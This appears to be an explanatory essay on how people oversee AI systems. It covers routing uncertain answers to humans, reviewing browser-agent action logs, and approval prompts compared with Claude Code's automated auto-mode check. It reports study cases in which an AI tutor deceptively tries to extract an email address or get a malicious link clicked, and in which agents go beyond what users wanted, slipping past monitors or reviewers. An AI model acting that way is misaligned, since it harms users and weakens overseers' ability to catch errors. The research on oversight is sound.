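Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like habituation, though the people who reach 50 requests may also be those who click fastest. Habituation within the session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have learned the habit elsewhere, or they may not have cared much because nothing of their own was at stake. Developers protecting their own files would presumably refuse more. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product that prompts users less often.

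### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If people have a limited number of careful decisions in them, software could settle the easy cases and pass on only those where the AI is unsure. Researchers call this routing or, when it combines human and AI decisions in one result, hybridization. If it sends people a share $s$ of the cases, and on those cases people are right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, overall accuracy changes by

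$$s(h-a).$$

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, people beat the AI by about 11 points on the 15% of sentences they received, so routing those sentences to them added about 1.6 points overall. Routing cases where the AI is unsure produces a gain only if people do better than the AI on those cases.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Yuzheng Xu and colleagues tested whether this happens across a wide range of tasks. Their 1,886 items came from nine sources and included factual questions, graduate-level science, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each item 20 times. After dropping four people who failed attention checks, the researchers had three to five answers per item from a pool of 420 people without specialist training.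 These people weren't quite working alone, because they could search the web and even use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI.

The researchers left out one set of 300 questions because the AI got over 98% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining items to adjust the confidence scores and choose the cut-offs for routing, and tested the result on the other 952.

| Who decided | Correct |
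|---|---|
| Majority of the people | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| AI, with people taking over some items (best rule) | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four questions. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so there may have been no real gain.

People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore have scored about 78%. The actual rules achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain and kept the AI's answer on at least 93% of items.

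One reason was that the AI's confidence was often similar whether it was right or wrong. On the transcripts about deception, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The other reason was that questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. On the items where the AI was least sure, it was right 37.7% of the time, but individual people working without its help were right only 28.4% of the time, so sending each of those items to one person would have made the results worse.

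People and the AI made different mistakes on some tasks. On one set of search questions, all 12 items that people got right and the AI got wrong needed a single lookup, while the AI did better on questions that chained several facts together. In one set of deception transcripts, people noticed an AI tutor getting someone to reveal a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Routing questions by type might therefore work better than routing them by confidence. Xu's team found these patterns by reading the results afterwards, and some rest on a handful of items, so such a rule would need testing on new questions.

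The results would also change with different participants and models. Experts might correct more of the AI's errors in science. A stronger model would make fewer errors, leaving people less to correct, and its remaining errors could be the ones people also find hardest.

### Showing the model's two best guesses

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the doubtful items. They selected the 191 items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and tested the results on 122 of them. A new group of people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

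Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from the 46 items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, a gap of only 16 points, even though the software had sent them these items so that they could catch errors.

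The gain also shrinks when several people answer the same question. A majority vote got 35.2% of the items right without help and 38.5% with the two suggestions. Asking three people and taking the majority answer therefore achieved much of what the suggestions did, but took three times the labour.

Suggestions helped most when they made an answer quicker to check, for example by telling people what to look for in a long story. They did harm on tedious items that a careful person could get right alone, because people could accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the work. People shown two answers tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right, instead of comparing them. Shuffling the order might reduce this, but it would also hide which answer the model ranked first.

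### Splitting a question into smaller ones

A reviewer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge one part of it. In the third arrangement that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller questions, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. The screen used orange to mark answers that scored below 0.8, and people had to answer those smaller questions themselves. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it split each question into about nine smaller questions and sent 20% of them to people.

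The table shows majority-vote results for the items the model was least confident about. The three deception sets appear together, and the last column includes some items from pilot rounds.

| Type of question (number of items) | People without help | With subtasks | AI alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need web searches (20) | 45% | 55% | 30% | 49% |
| Long stories (16) | 38% | 63% | 63% | 0.5% |
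| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions (11) | 0% | 18% | 0% | 33% |
| Logic and other reasoning puzzles (46) | 28% | 26% | 26% | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (12) | 50% | 8% | 33% | 21% |
| Spotting a deceptive AI (17) | 53% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| All 122 | 35% | 30% | 38% | 20% |

Overall, splitting the questions did worse than having people answer them whole. It beat both the AI and people only on the web-search questions and the expert exam, and on the exam the improvement came from two questions. The web-search questions suited the method because each combined several facts that a person could look up separately. Splitting also produced a gain on long stories, but people received almost none of the subtasks, and the result only matched what the AI achieved alone.

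The method failed completely on deception because the model broke down the conversation's topic instead of the question of deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor with a hidden goal tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so nobody could answer that question. On some science questions, the model answered every subtask with high confidence, sent none to people and reached the wrong conclusion.

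Splitting the speed-limit question could go wrong in the same way. The model might estimate how many injuries the lower limit would prevent, how much traffic would move to other roads and how much longer journeys would take, then combine the estimates into a recommendation. The council member could check all three estimates without ever seeing the question of how much delay is worth accepting to prevent those injuries.

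People who answered subtasks showed no sign of the overreliance that the two suggestions produced. The researchers attribute this to people not seeing the model's answers, but they also describe a screen that displayed the model's proposed answers. A simpler explanation is that the model, not the person, wrote the final answer, so people had less to adopt. The groups were small, and a single item could move some percentages by more than 20 points before the deception sets were combined.

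### Reviewing a long series of actions

An agent that uses a web browser can take dozens of steps before it reports a result, and any of them may contain an error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people review such work in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that lists each action with summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

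In the first study, people asked the agent to do ordinary errands. One was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. Others missed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Participants found the agent's record of its actions long and repetitive, and some who had doubts about it didn't check.

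The second study compared three summaries the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited its evidence, and a checklist listed the result's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong results 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is only suggestive. But several participants said they had accepted a wrong result because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy without showing how well the agent carried out each step.

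In the final study, the checklist was part of a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant action and screenshot. People judged four results with this interface and four with the original display, and half of the results in each set were wrong. The table gives acceptance rates calculated from the reported averages.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
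| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Accepted when right | 92% | 100% |
| Accepted when wrong | 46% | 46% |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when recognising an error (seconds) | 271 | 230 |

People made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface, too small a difference to count as a meaningful effect. Judging from the figures, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the extra correct judgements came from accepting right results. People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, but that difference is also uncertain because there were so few people.

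The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, and that doubt might have led a reviewer to look again or ask a colleague. With the new interface, the difference disappeared, possibly because of the green check marks. These showed what the agent reported doing, so a requirement still got a check mark when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining such an interface with cognitive forcing, which might restore some of the doubt.

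Participants had about five minutes per result, with free use of the web, and many simply did the task themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. It also suggests that people in a hurry would catch fewer errors.

### Approving an agent's actions

Some agents ask for approval as they work, so that a person can stop a harmful action before it happens. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its August 2026 figure was 97%.

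A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users refuse about 3% of ordinary requests, and the testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, so discrimination would be about 11 percentage points. After 50 requests, it would be about two points. These figures are rough because the two groups were different people doing different work.

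Because the default was to ask about everything, many users had already found ways to avoid the requests, including turning them off entirely. By the time of the August report, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an alternative in March, in which a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August, and in October the company said it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. Users now see no approval request for most actions. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

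The automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers stopped only six that it would have let through, so having them review everything as well would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%. An earlier version of the check did less well on harder cases. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, often because the check treated a vague instruction as permission. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

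People behave differently when an agent asks about something larger. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they describe a choice that the user has a view on. The figure suggests that people read plans before answering, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because some of these rejections must be changes of mind or requests for more detail.

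Experienced users also supervise agents differently. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and users who let an agent run without approvals have more to interrupt. This kind of supervision also requires users to keep watching, and the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

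An agent can also decide when to ask. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and an agent has no reason to stop when it is confident in a wrong answer.

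An agent estimating injuries for the council member would therefore do better to ask her only a few questions, all about choices that change the result. For example, it should ask whether a road with no side streets is a fair comparison for hers before basing its estimate on one. She can judge that, but she has no useful opinion on whether the agent should open the next web page. In the aquarium task, the three people who noticed that prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation, so even a perfectly accurate agent would have had to ask.
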